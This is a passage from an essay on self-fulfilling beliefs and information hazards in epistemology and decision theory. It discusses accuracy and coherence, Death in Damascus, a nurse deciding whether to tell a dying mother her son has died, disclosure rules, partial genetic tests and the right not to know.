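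Konek and Levinstein count an agent as irrational if she prefers some other state of belief to her own, or if her evidence requires her to prefer one. On this view, Emily is rational only if she believes what she sees, and Alice only if her credence is 0.5. Bob is rational whatever he believes, because his credence always matches the chances.

The verdict on Emily depends on an extra principle. Someone with a credence of 0 that the child is there will consider that credence accurate if she judges it by her own credences. Konek and Levinstein therefore require her to judge it by the chances she knows, even where her credences differ from them. They admit that this principle gives the wrong answer if she could gain accuracy by being mistaken about the chances themselves. A critic could also say that the principle is just a requirement to respect her evidence, and that accuracy therefore doesn't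 explain why taking the bribe is irrational.

Another objection, which they attribute to Carr, is that a rational Emily knows she would have been more accurate if she had taken the bribe, so it is odd to describe her rationality as a means to accuracy. They answer with an analogy. A man could guarantee that his wife gets what she wants for her birthday by buying her socks and slipping her a pill that makes her want socks. Paying attention to what she already wants is less certain to work, but when it does, the present matches her wants in the right way. Similarly, they say, a rational agent should become accurate by fitting her credences to the world rather than by changing the world to fit her credences.

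The analogy explains what is wrong with the bribe, but it gives up part of what the theory was meant to achieve. Konek and Levinstein still call their view consequentialist, because the value of states determines which states are rational. But Berker defines a teleological theory as one that treats value as something to promote, and Konek and Levinstein's agent isn't supposed to promote accuracy. By his definition, their view avoids the trade-offs by giving up teleology.

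### When incoherent credences are more accurate

The facts can also depend on a belief in such a way that no credence matches them. Konek and Levinstein describe a harsher version of Promotion, in which Alice's boss is certain to promote her if her credence that she will be promoted is below one half, and certain not to otherwise. If her credence is 0.4, she can work out that she will be promoted, so her credence should be 1. If it is 1, she can work out that she won't be promoted, so it should be 0.

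Michael Caie used a similar case in 2013 to argue that it can be rational to have incoherent credences (ones that break the laws of probability). Those laws require Alice's credences in being promoted and in not being promoted to add up to 1. The most accurate credences they allow her are 0.5 for each, in which case she isn't promoted and her total inaccuracy is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If she instead raises her credence in not being promoted to 1 and keeps the other at 0.5, she still isn't promoted, but her total inaccuracy falls to 0.5² + 0² = 0.25.

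This conflicts with a well-known argument for coherence that James Joyce published in 1998. Joyce proved that for any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that are more accurate whatever the facts turn out to be. Alice's credences of 0.5 and 1 are no exception, as a comparison with 0.25 and 0.75 shows:

| Credences (promoted, not promoted) | Inaccuracy if promoted | Inaccuracy if not promoted |
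|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1 (incoherent) | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 (coherent) | 1.125 | 0.125 |

The coherent credences are more accurate in both columns. But if Alice adopted them, her credence in the promotion would be below one half, so she would be promoted and her inaccuracy would be 1.125 instead of the 0.25 she gets with her incoherent credences. Joyce's argument compares credences within a column, just as the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem compares acts within a state. Followers of CDT can defend the comparison of acts by saying that the agent's choice has no effect on which state is actual. Alice can't use this defense, because her credence determines her boss's decision.

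Carr accepts that Caie's incoherent credences maximise accuracy and takes this as further evidence that maximising accuracy isn't what makes credences rational. Konek and Levinstein conclude that Alice is irrational whatever she believes. They say that the world sometimes makes rationality impossible, and that a theory of rationality isn't at fault for implying this.

The table below compares the two standards for a single credence *x*, which in Imps is Emily's credence in the child she sees.

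| Case | Chance of what depends on *x* | Most accurate to adopt | Fits the facts once adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | *x* | 0 or 1 | Any |
| Promotion | 1 − *x* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Imps | 1 − *x*/2 for each of the ten | 0 | 1 |
| Promotion, harsher boss | 1 if *x* is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | None |

### Surviving as well as being right

So far Bob has cared only about accuracy, which gives him no reason to prefer a successful jump to a fatal one. Now suppose that he also wants to survive. Let survival be worth *V* to him, where 1 is the difference between a perfectly accurate credence and a completely inaccurate one. If he has to jump, a credence of *x* is worth

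*Vx* − *x*(1 − *x*).

At 0 this is 0, and at 1 it is *V*. Both extremes are equally accurate, so even a slight preference for survival makes certainty of success the best belief. William James made this point in his essay *The Sentiment of Rationality*, which Carr quotes: "Believe, and you shall be right, for you shall save yourself."

Bob may not be able to get there by small improvements. If *V* is 0.2, the value of his credence falls as *x* rises from 0 to 0.4, then rises. A little extra confidence would make a pessimistic Bob less accurate without adding much to his chance of survival. If *V* is at least 1, as it presumably is when someone's life is at stake, every increase in confidence raises the value.

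Bob's confidence is both useful and true, unlike the falsehood in Omega's black box or a comforting belief that one is healthy. On Konek and Levinstein's view, his evidence permits every credence, so he can let his wish to live settle which one he has without misjudging anything. On Carr's stricter view, if Bob's earlier credences require a credence of 0.5 after he learns how his confidence affects the outcome, moving to 1 may be wise, but he does it for a practical reason and breaks a rule of rational belief.

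The same wish has a different effect in Promotion. The more Alice wants the job, the more she gains by wrongly expecting not to get it. If the job is worth *V* to her on the same scale, her best credence that she will get it is 0.5 − *V*/6, until it reaches 0 when *V* is 3. At *V* = 1.5 her best credence is 0.25, although she knows that having it would make her actual chance 0.75.

Most real cases of confidence are in between, because confidence helps but doesn't guarantee success. Suppose Bob's chance is 0.2 + 0.6*x*. The only credence that matches his chance is then 0.5. Being certain of success would raise his chance from 0.5 to 0.8 and lower his expected inaccuracy from 0.25 to 0.2, but he would be surer than his evidence warranted. His interest in surviving therefore conflicts with what Konek and Levinstein would count as rational belief. Their harmless way of choosing between self-fulfilling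 beliefs works only when the chance follows the credence exactly.

A self-fulfilling belief can be rational even in a medical case from Berker that seems to count against all such beliefs. As Carr describes it, a patient will recover if she believes she will, but she has evidence that 80% of people with her illness don't. Intuitively, she isn't epistemically required to believe that she will recover, even though the belief would be true. But if she comes to believe it and knows that the belief guarantees her recovery, the 80% figure no longer describes her chances, because she has better evidence about her own case.

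### Death in Damascus

Bob's belief about what he will achieve can support itself, but an agent's belief about what she will *choose* can undermine that choice. The standard example comes from an old tale, which *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (Slezak 2005) retells in W. Somerset Maugham's version. A servant meets Death in the market in Baghdad, takes his master's horse and flees to Samarra. Death tells the master that he was astonished to see the servant in Baghdad, because they had an appointment that night in Samarra.

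In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper turned the tale into a decision problem called *Death in Damascus*. A woman meets Death in Damascus and learns that he is coming for her tomorrow. He will wait in whichever city he predicted she would be in, and his predictions are never wrong. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo.

Let survival be worth 1 and dying 0, and let *q* be her credence that she will go to Aleppo. Since Death is never wrong, *q* is also her credence that he will be waiting there. Under CDT, staying is then worth *q* and fleeing is worth 1 − *q*, so whichever option she becomes confident she will take, the other looks better. Carr notes that on some views, intending to do something requires believing that you will do it. If so, the woman can't form a plan without acquiring a belief that makes the alternative look better.

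A follower of EDT avoids this problem. She values each city at 0, because going there is conclusive evidence that Death is there too, so she may as well stay and save the fare.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey called an act ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent is sure she will do it. For a follower of CDT in Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable, because under CDT it is worth $1,000 more than taking only box B, whatever she expects to do. Her trouble in Death in Damascus is that neither act is ratifiable.

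Konek and Levinstein use a similar standard for credences: a credence passes if it still looks accurate to someone who knows she has it. Every credence passes in Leap, and none does with the harsher boss. They compare Alice's position with that of Betsy, who must choose between two buttons, A and B, that can sense her preferences. If she prefers A, then A pays $50 and B pays $100. If she prefers B, then B pays $50 and A pays $100. If she has no preference, A pays $10 and B pays nothing. Whatever her preferences are, she ought to have different ones, and Konek and Levinstein accept that she can't be rational. Isaacs and Levinstein's objection to requiring ratifiability applies here too, because Betsy has to press one of the buttons and it doesn't help her to hear that either choice would be irrational.

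Slezak goes further and holds that an agent facing a perfect predictor has no right choice. Because the prediction mirrors her own decision, he argues, she is trying to take account of a choice she hasn't yet made, which makes the problem a disguised paradox of self-reference. This objection may be fair against a predictor with supernatural powers, but it doesn't apply to Alice or Bob, whose beliefs change the facts by ordinary means, through nerves and an insecure boss.

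The woman in Damascus could also toss a coin to choose a city. If Death can't predict the toss, she has an even chance of surviving. A follower of EDT would pay up to half the value of her life for that coin, since she expects to die without it. A follower of CDT would pay nothing. If *q* is one half, she values staying and fleeing at one half each, the same as the toss, and if *q* is anything else, she thinks one of the cities is better than the coin. She refuses to pay even though she can be sure Death will be in whichever city she picks unaided. She mistakenly values both cities at more than choosing unaided is worth, whereas in Middle Knowledge a follower of CDT values both boxes at less than choosing unaided is worth.

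## Telling or withholding a harmful truth

Sometimes one person decides whether another learns a harmful truth. In Bostrom's example, a dying mother's only son has died in a distant war. If the letter with the news reaches her nurse first, the nurse can't ask the mother whether she wants to hear it, because the question would give the news away.

Most bad news reaches people eventually, so hiding it usually only postpones their distress. Bostrom describes a dying woman because delaying a letter with bad news for a short time would spare her that distress completely, which is a strong reason to withhold it. Some of the reasons to give her the letter are practical. She may want to change her will, and patients may trust nurses less if nurses hide bad news.

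There would be another reason to give her the letter even if her will were in order and nobody found out about it. On some views of well-being, ignorance of her son's death makes her life go worse, however happy it leaves her. Let *D* be the harm of the distress that the letter causes and *K* the benefit of knowing. Practical matters aside, she is better off with the letter only if *K* is larger than *D*. People who think that only feelings matter to well-being set *K* at 0. Others have to say how large it is. It may be small, since she would be mistaken for only a few days of a long life, or it may be larger, since she might spend those days looking forward to her son's return.

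### Bostrom's responses

Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it. Information is so beneficial that people may gather and spread too little of it, even allowing for the harm, and ignorance has its own dangers. This is a sensible presumption about information in general, but the nurse knows what this letter contains and roughly what it will do.

A person can also tolerate a hazard or insure against it. Someone about to take a genetic test could insure against losing his income, but he would have to do so before he got the result. The insurance would cover only losses that money can compensate for, so it could not make up for the mother's grief.

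People can also put less effort into finding things out or passing them on. A filmgoer who dislikes spoilers can skip the reviews, but then misses any useful advice in them.

When partial information causes the harm, more information may remedy it. The woman with the sealed crate lost $50 on average by looking inside, because the buyer knew she had looked but couldn't see the contents himself. If she also shows him the contents, they can agree on $1,100 for a full crate and $100 for an empty one. She then averages $600, as much as if neither of them had looked. This remedy doesn't help the mother, because further facts about her son's death might console her a little but wouldn't change the fact that he died.

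The nurse could instead choose how and in what circumstances to give the news. Bostrom notes that a vivid description can set off reactions that a dry account of the same event doesn't. A bioethicist interviewed by Zocdoc, a booking service for medical appointments, thinks doctors may delay bad news until the patient's spouse arrives, because the patient still learns the truth. These choices can reduce *D* without giving up *K*, but not to zero, since the mother's grief comes mainly from the death.

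Bostrom warns against assuming that suppression is the natural response. Policies that restrict information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that a country that is open in peacetime ends up stronger, even militarily, and that people who keep secrets are poor judges of whether secrecy is necessary. Access to deeper secrets gives them status and power, so they tend to see publication as a danger. Similarly, a doctor who hides a diagnosis avoids a painful conversation, which is a reason to doubt her claim that she did it for the patient.

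Suppression can also draw attention, as it did with the removed basilisk post. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a book he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Similarly, a mother on a hospital ward who sees the nurse pocket an envelope will worry more than one who never sees an envelope.

### What silence reveals

In *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, Caplin and Leahy (2004) ask how much a policy maker should tell an ill-informed citizen whose beliefs affect his well-being. They show that economists can't answer this question with a standard utility function, which they infer from people's choices. Caplin and Leahy instead combine their own model of anticipatory utility with a theory of games in which payoffs depend partly on beliefs.

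What a listener learns from an expert's silence depends on when the expert would have spoken, so an expert who reports only good news to spare people's feelings can still reveal bad news by saying nothing. Suppose a patient thinks it 50% likely that he is ill, and knows that his doctor has his test result. If he also knows that she always reports a good result, he can conclude from her silence that he is ill.

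Now suppose she reports good news to only half of her healthy patients, picked at random. Of 100 patients, she reassures 25, and says nothing to the other 25 healthy ones or to the 50 who are ill. Silence then raises a patient's chance of illness from one half to 50/75, or two thirds. In general, if his prior probability of being healthy is *p* and she reassures a fraction α of healthy patients, then after silence his probability of being ill is

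(1 − *p*)/(1 − α*p*).

This equals his original 1 − *p* only if α is 0, meaning she never reassures anyone. To keep her ill patients from being certain they are ill, she must leave some healthy ones in needless doubt.

She will find this hard to do, because telling a healthy patient cheers him up and has no effect on what her ill patients already believe. If she always gives in and her patients know it, those who hear nothing can again conclude that they are ill. The same reasoning applies to degrees of illness. If a disease can be mild, moderate or severe, a patient who hears nothing fears something in between, so the doctor reassures the mild cases. Silence then means moderate or severe, which gives her a reason to tell the moderate cases too, and the remaining patients can infer that their cases are severe.

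This reasoning assumes that the patient knows what the doctor wants him to feel. Mezzetti (2020) studies experts who can prove what they say but whose bias could go in either direction, and finds that some of them can lead the listener to exactly the outcome they want. A patient learns less from his doctor's silence if he can't tell whether she wants to comfort him or frighten him into giving up smoking.

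A patient has reason to doubt even good news from a doctor who can't prove what she says. Schweizer and Szech (2018), in *Optimal Revelation of Life-Changing Information*, describe a 2006 model by Kőszegi in which a caring doctor is tempted to play down an illness as long as the patient still accepts treatment. She might tell him that he is basically fine but should have the treatment to be on the safe side. Because the patient understands this temptation, the doctor can credibly give him only a rough idea of his condition.

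### Advisers who commit to a rule

The doctor has these problems because she decides what to say after she has seen the result. Lipnowski and Mathevet (2015), in *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, consider a well-meaning adviser who commits to a rule for what to disclose before she knows the truth. They think such commitment is often realistic. For example, a regulator decides what sellers must disclose without knowing the facts of any particular sale. If patients have a legal right to see their results, a doctor can choose which tests to run but must reveal whatever they show.

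Their answer depends on how the listener feels about having the information and on what he can do with it. A job candidate about to give a talk may not want to know whether his slides contain embarrassing typos if he can't get to his laptop, because knowing would only make him self-conscious. If he has the laptop, he wants to know so that he can correct them.

Let *U*(*q*) be the utility of the best act available to someone with credence *q*, including how it feels to have that credence. The adviser should tell him everything if *U* is convex and nothing if *U* is concave. If *U* is convex in some places and concave in others, telling part of the truth can be best. People who like information for its own sake always have a convex *U*, since being able to use the information only makes it more valuable.

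In one of their examples, a patient whose chance of illness is *q* chooses a level of precaution from 0 to 1. The ideal level is 1 if he is ill and 0 if he is healthy, and he loses the square of his distance from it. He also dislikes certainty, so being in doubt is worth *kq*(1 − *q*) to him. His best precaution is *q*, which has an expected loss of *q*(1 − *q*), so

*U*(*q*) = (*k* − 1)*q*(1 − *q*).

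If *k* is below 1, this is convex, and the doctor should tell him everything even though he dislikes knowing. If *k* is above 1, she should tell him nothing.

Now suppose that no precaution above 0.6 is possible, so the patient can't make full use of very bad news. Let *k* be 0.5 and his initial chance of illness 50%. Telling him nothing is worth −0.125, telling him everything −0.080, and the best rule −0.074. Under the best rule, the doctor tells about 82% of healthy patients that they need do nothing, and tells everyone else, including all who are ill, to take the strongest precaution available. Patients told to take it have about an 85% chance of being ill. On average, patients do slightly better under this rule than under full disclosure, but about 18% of healthy patients give up smoking, say, because of a warning the doctor knew they didn't need.

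Temptation can also make it best to tell part of the truth. Suppose a client must choose between investing and a holiday in Hawaii. In his considered judgment, investing is worth 0.5 and the holiday is worth nothing. There is a 60% chance of perfect weather in Hawaii, and the more likely he thinks perfect weather is, the more it hurts him to stay at home and invest. If his adviser says nothing about the weather, he invests, but temptation reduces his payoff by 0.2, to 0.3. If she always tells him the forecast, he invests only when it is going to rain, which is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 on average. Her best rule is to tell him to go on holiday in one third of the cases where the weather will be perfect, and to invest in all other cases. She then tells him to invest 80% of the time. When she does, he thinks rain is 50% likely and isn't tempted, so the rule is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 on average.

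If a listener suffers in proportion to how far his credence moves, partial disclosure is never better for him than both full disclosure and none. A test that moves his credence 40% of the way to certainty, whichever way it comes out, causes exactly 40% of the discomfort of a perfect test. It gives at most 40% of the practical benefit, because the value of information for decisions is convex in his credence. So if the partial test is worth taking, the perfect test is at least as good.

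An adviser need only recommend an action to someone who dislikes information in itself, because anything further would cause him discomfort without improving his choice. The published version of Lipnowski and Mathevet's paper applies this result to the debate about mandatory disclosure. The result fails for people who like information, and may also fail if the adviser's interests differ from the listener's.

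A recommendation can still reveal the truth. If the nurse suggests naming a second heir only when she knows the son is dead, the mother may guess why. If the hospital suggests it to every patient, the mother can put her will in order without learning anything about her son.

### A test that reveals part of the result

Schweizer and Szech design a test for an incurable genetic disease such as Huntington's. Their patient gets anticipatory utility from his credence that he is healthy, but he plans his life less well without a clear answer. They assume he is most sensitive to bad news when he has little hope left. The best test for him usually has two possible results. A good result proves he is healthy, while a bad one lowers his hope without destroying it.

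Let *q* be the patient's credence that he is healthy, √*q* his felt utility and (4/9)*q*(1 − *q*) the loss from planning without knowing. If he starts at 50%, his options are:

| Test | Chance of a good result | Credence of health after a bad result | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.596 |
| Perfect | 1/2 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Partial | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.611 |

The partial test clears two thirds of healthy people and nobody who is ill, and no other test is better for him. If his initial credence that he is healthy were 25% or less, he would do best with no test. If it were 75%, as it is for someone whose grandparent is affected and whose parent hasn't taken the test, the best test would clear eight ninths of healthy people. A bad result would again leave him with a credence of 25%.

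A laboratory can run a test of this kind by mixing blood from two people at risk. The test is positive if either person carries the gene, so a clean result means that neither does. If each has an independent 50% risk, a healthy person has a 50% chance of a clean result, and a positive result raises each person's chance of carrying the gene to two thirds. The doctor who reassured half of her healthy patients produced the same figures, but she had to keep quiet about what she knew. With the mixed sample, nobody knows more than the patient does, so nobody is tempted to reassure him.

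The patient can lose this protection later if the other person takes a precise test and turns out to be healthy, because the patient can then infer that he carries the gene. A healthy person may also resent a bad result from a laboratory that could have cleared him, even if he accepted the risk beforehand.

At present, someone too frightened to take a precise test learns nothing. Schweizer and Szech suggest keeping precise tests but also offering ones that clear a quarter, a half or three quarters of healthy people, since a doctor can't know exactly how a patient feels. The same design suits people who care more about going from 90% to 100% certainty of good news than from 50% to 60%.

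A test designer may also consider other people. In a 2003 paper that Schweizer and Szech describe, Caplin and Kfir Eliaz propose HIV certificates that only partially reveal test results, because some people would avoid a perfect test and might then infect others. *Information Greenhouse* (2024) studies a doctor who can also use what she discloses after a test to reward the patient for taking it. This works only if the patient finds the information more useful than painful.

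### What the agent can do for herself

An agent who wants to avoid a harmful truth has to know something about it. If she knows enough to be sure that it is terrible, she may already have suffered the harm. But as Golman and colleagues point out, she can know that information exists without knowing its content. For example, a lecturer can leave her teaching ratings unread without any idea whether they are good.

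Declining to look therefore works if the agent knows the question but not the answer, and her refusal doesn't depend on the answer. Suppose the mother thinks there is a 10% chance that her son is dead, and an 80% chance that he will write this month if he is alive. If she asks the nurse to bring her only good news, a month without a letter raises her probability that he is dead to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 36%. If she refuses all letters, she learns nothing from not getting one, but she also misses any that her son writes.

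People sometimes try to avoid information they already have. Golman and colleagues give the example of people not logging in to a bank account they know is empty. In an experiment by Timothy Brock and Joe Balloun, participants could press a button to remove static from recorded speeches. Smokers were more eager to remove the static from a speech that denied a link between smoking and cancer than from one that supported it. People may be able to ignore an empty bank account in this way, but the mother couldn't ignore her son's death.

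An agent who fears what she would do with a truth can bind herself before she learns it. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he blocks his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. He could prepare because Circe had told him what the song does to people without exposing him to it. But binding doesn't help someone who is harmed by the knowledge itself, such as a reader who learns a novel's ending in advance.

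She can instead let a trusted person look and act for her, as the machine did with box B. A friend could read a patient's test result and manage his savings accordingly. But the patient may infer the result from any change he can see. The friend also has to live with knowing the result and hide her feelings, and the patient can't check her honesty without looking for himself. Lipnowski and Mathevet suggest telling the sex of an unborn child to whichever parent is less bothered by knowing it, and letting that parent decide what to tell the other. They show that this works when there are only two possibilities, but with more than two, the best message for one person may not include all the information in the best message for the other.

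A patient can reduce these problems by telling the doctor to contact him only if he can do something about the result. Suppose he has an 80% chance of being healthy, a 10% chance of having a treatable disease and a 10% chance of having an untreatable one. If the doctor doesn't call, the patient's chance of having the untreatable disease rises only to 1/9, or about 11%, while his chance of being healthy rises to 89%. He still finds out if he has a treatable disease, and he avoids almost all of the dread. The rule works only if the doctor never calls healthy patients to reassure them. It works less well when untreatable diseases are common, and patients who want to plan for an untreatable disease lose the chance to do so.

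This is a policy that the agent fixes before there is anything to learn. Policies can also help against predictors, who may not send a letter to someone who won't respond to it. But the agent has to foresee the kind of truth involved, and sometimes merely raising the subject causes most of the harm. Suppose a woman has never heard that her father had Huntington's disease. A doctor who asks whether she wants the test has to explain why, which raises her estimate of her own risk from almost nothing to 50%. None of these remedies helps her unless she adopted it before anyone mentioned the disease. A doctor can avoid this only by asking all patients in advance what kinds of news they want. The hospital could have asked the mother this when she was admitted.

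### The right not to know

If the mother had said on admission that she wanted no bad news from the war, a *right not to know* would require the nurse to follow her wish. Respecting a patient's wish differs from letting doctors decide for their patients. Cox and Fritz (2025), in *In Defence of Causing Patients to Worry*, recall that fifty years ago doctors commonly kept terminal cancer diagnoses from patients.

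The case for the right not to know rests partly on autonomy, since people have a strong claim to decide what knowledge they must live with. It also rests on their well-being. Golman and colleagues count the pleasure and pain of beliefs as a legitimate part of a person's welfare, and note that someone at risk of a genetic disorder may live happily until symptoms appear. Ignorance is also easier to reverse than knowledge, since a patient who declines a test can usually take it later but can't unlearn the result once he has it.

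One objection is that people overestimate how badly they will take the news. The economist Russell Golman told the American Association for Physician Leadership that people often recover from bad news but don't expect to. Psychiatric Times (2025) describes a doctor whose patients with suspected cancer grew calmer once they had their results, even if they had only a week to live. But this is one doctor's recollection of patients who were already anxious, so it is weak evidence about the mother, who is at peace and has no time to recover.

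Autonomy can also count against the right not to know. A person who doesn't know she is ill can't plan for her illness or tell exactly what she is giving up by refusing to find out. Cox and Fritz defend telling patients even about uncertain diagnoses that will worry them. But people make many choices without knowing everything they are giving up, and we don't usually think this makes those choices invalid. The objection is much stronger against a doctor who withholds a diagnosis without asking than against a patient who has thought about it and declined to hear it.

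Honesty limits how far the right extends. The nurse can stay silent until the mother asks for news of her son. A refusal to answer will then make the mother suspect the worst, and a lie will make reassurance less valuable to other patients. Suppose 10% of patients are ill, and doctors tell every healthy patient and half of the ill ones that they are healthy. A patient who hears this still has a 5/95 chance of being ill, or about 5%, so healthy patients can no longer be sure that they are well. An advance agreement lets the nurse decline to answer without deceiving anyone, but only if she also declines when the news is good.

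The right not to know is strongest when the truth would harm only the person who learned it. Convergence Analysis, a research group, suggests calling such cases "knowledge hazards". The right is weaker when ignorance endangers others, as when someone who avoids an HIV test infects a partner.

In genetic testing, one relative's wish to know can conflict with another's wish not to. Suppose a man whose mother had Huntington's disease doesn't want to know whether he carries the gene, but his adult daughter wants to take the test before having children. If she has inherited the gene from his side of the family, he must carry it too. If she hasn't, his own risk falls from one half to one third. She has the stronger claim because she needs the result for a decision of her own, and he can remain ignorant if she keeps it from him. But she has to hide a good result as well as a bad one, because if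 he knows she would share good news, he can infer bad news from her silence.
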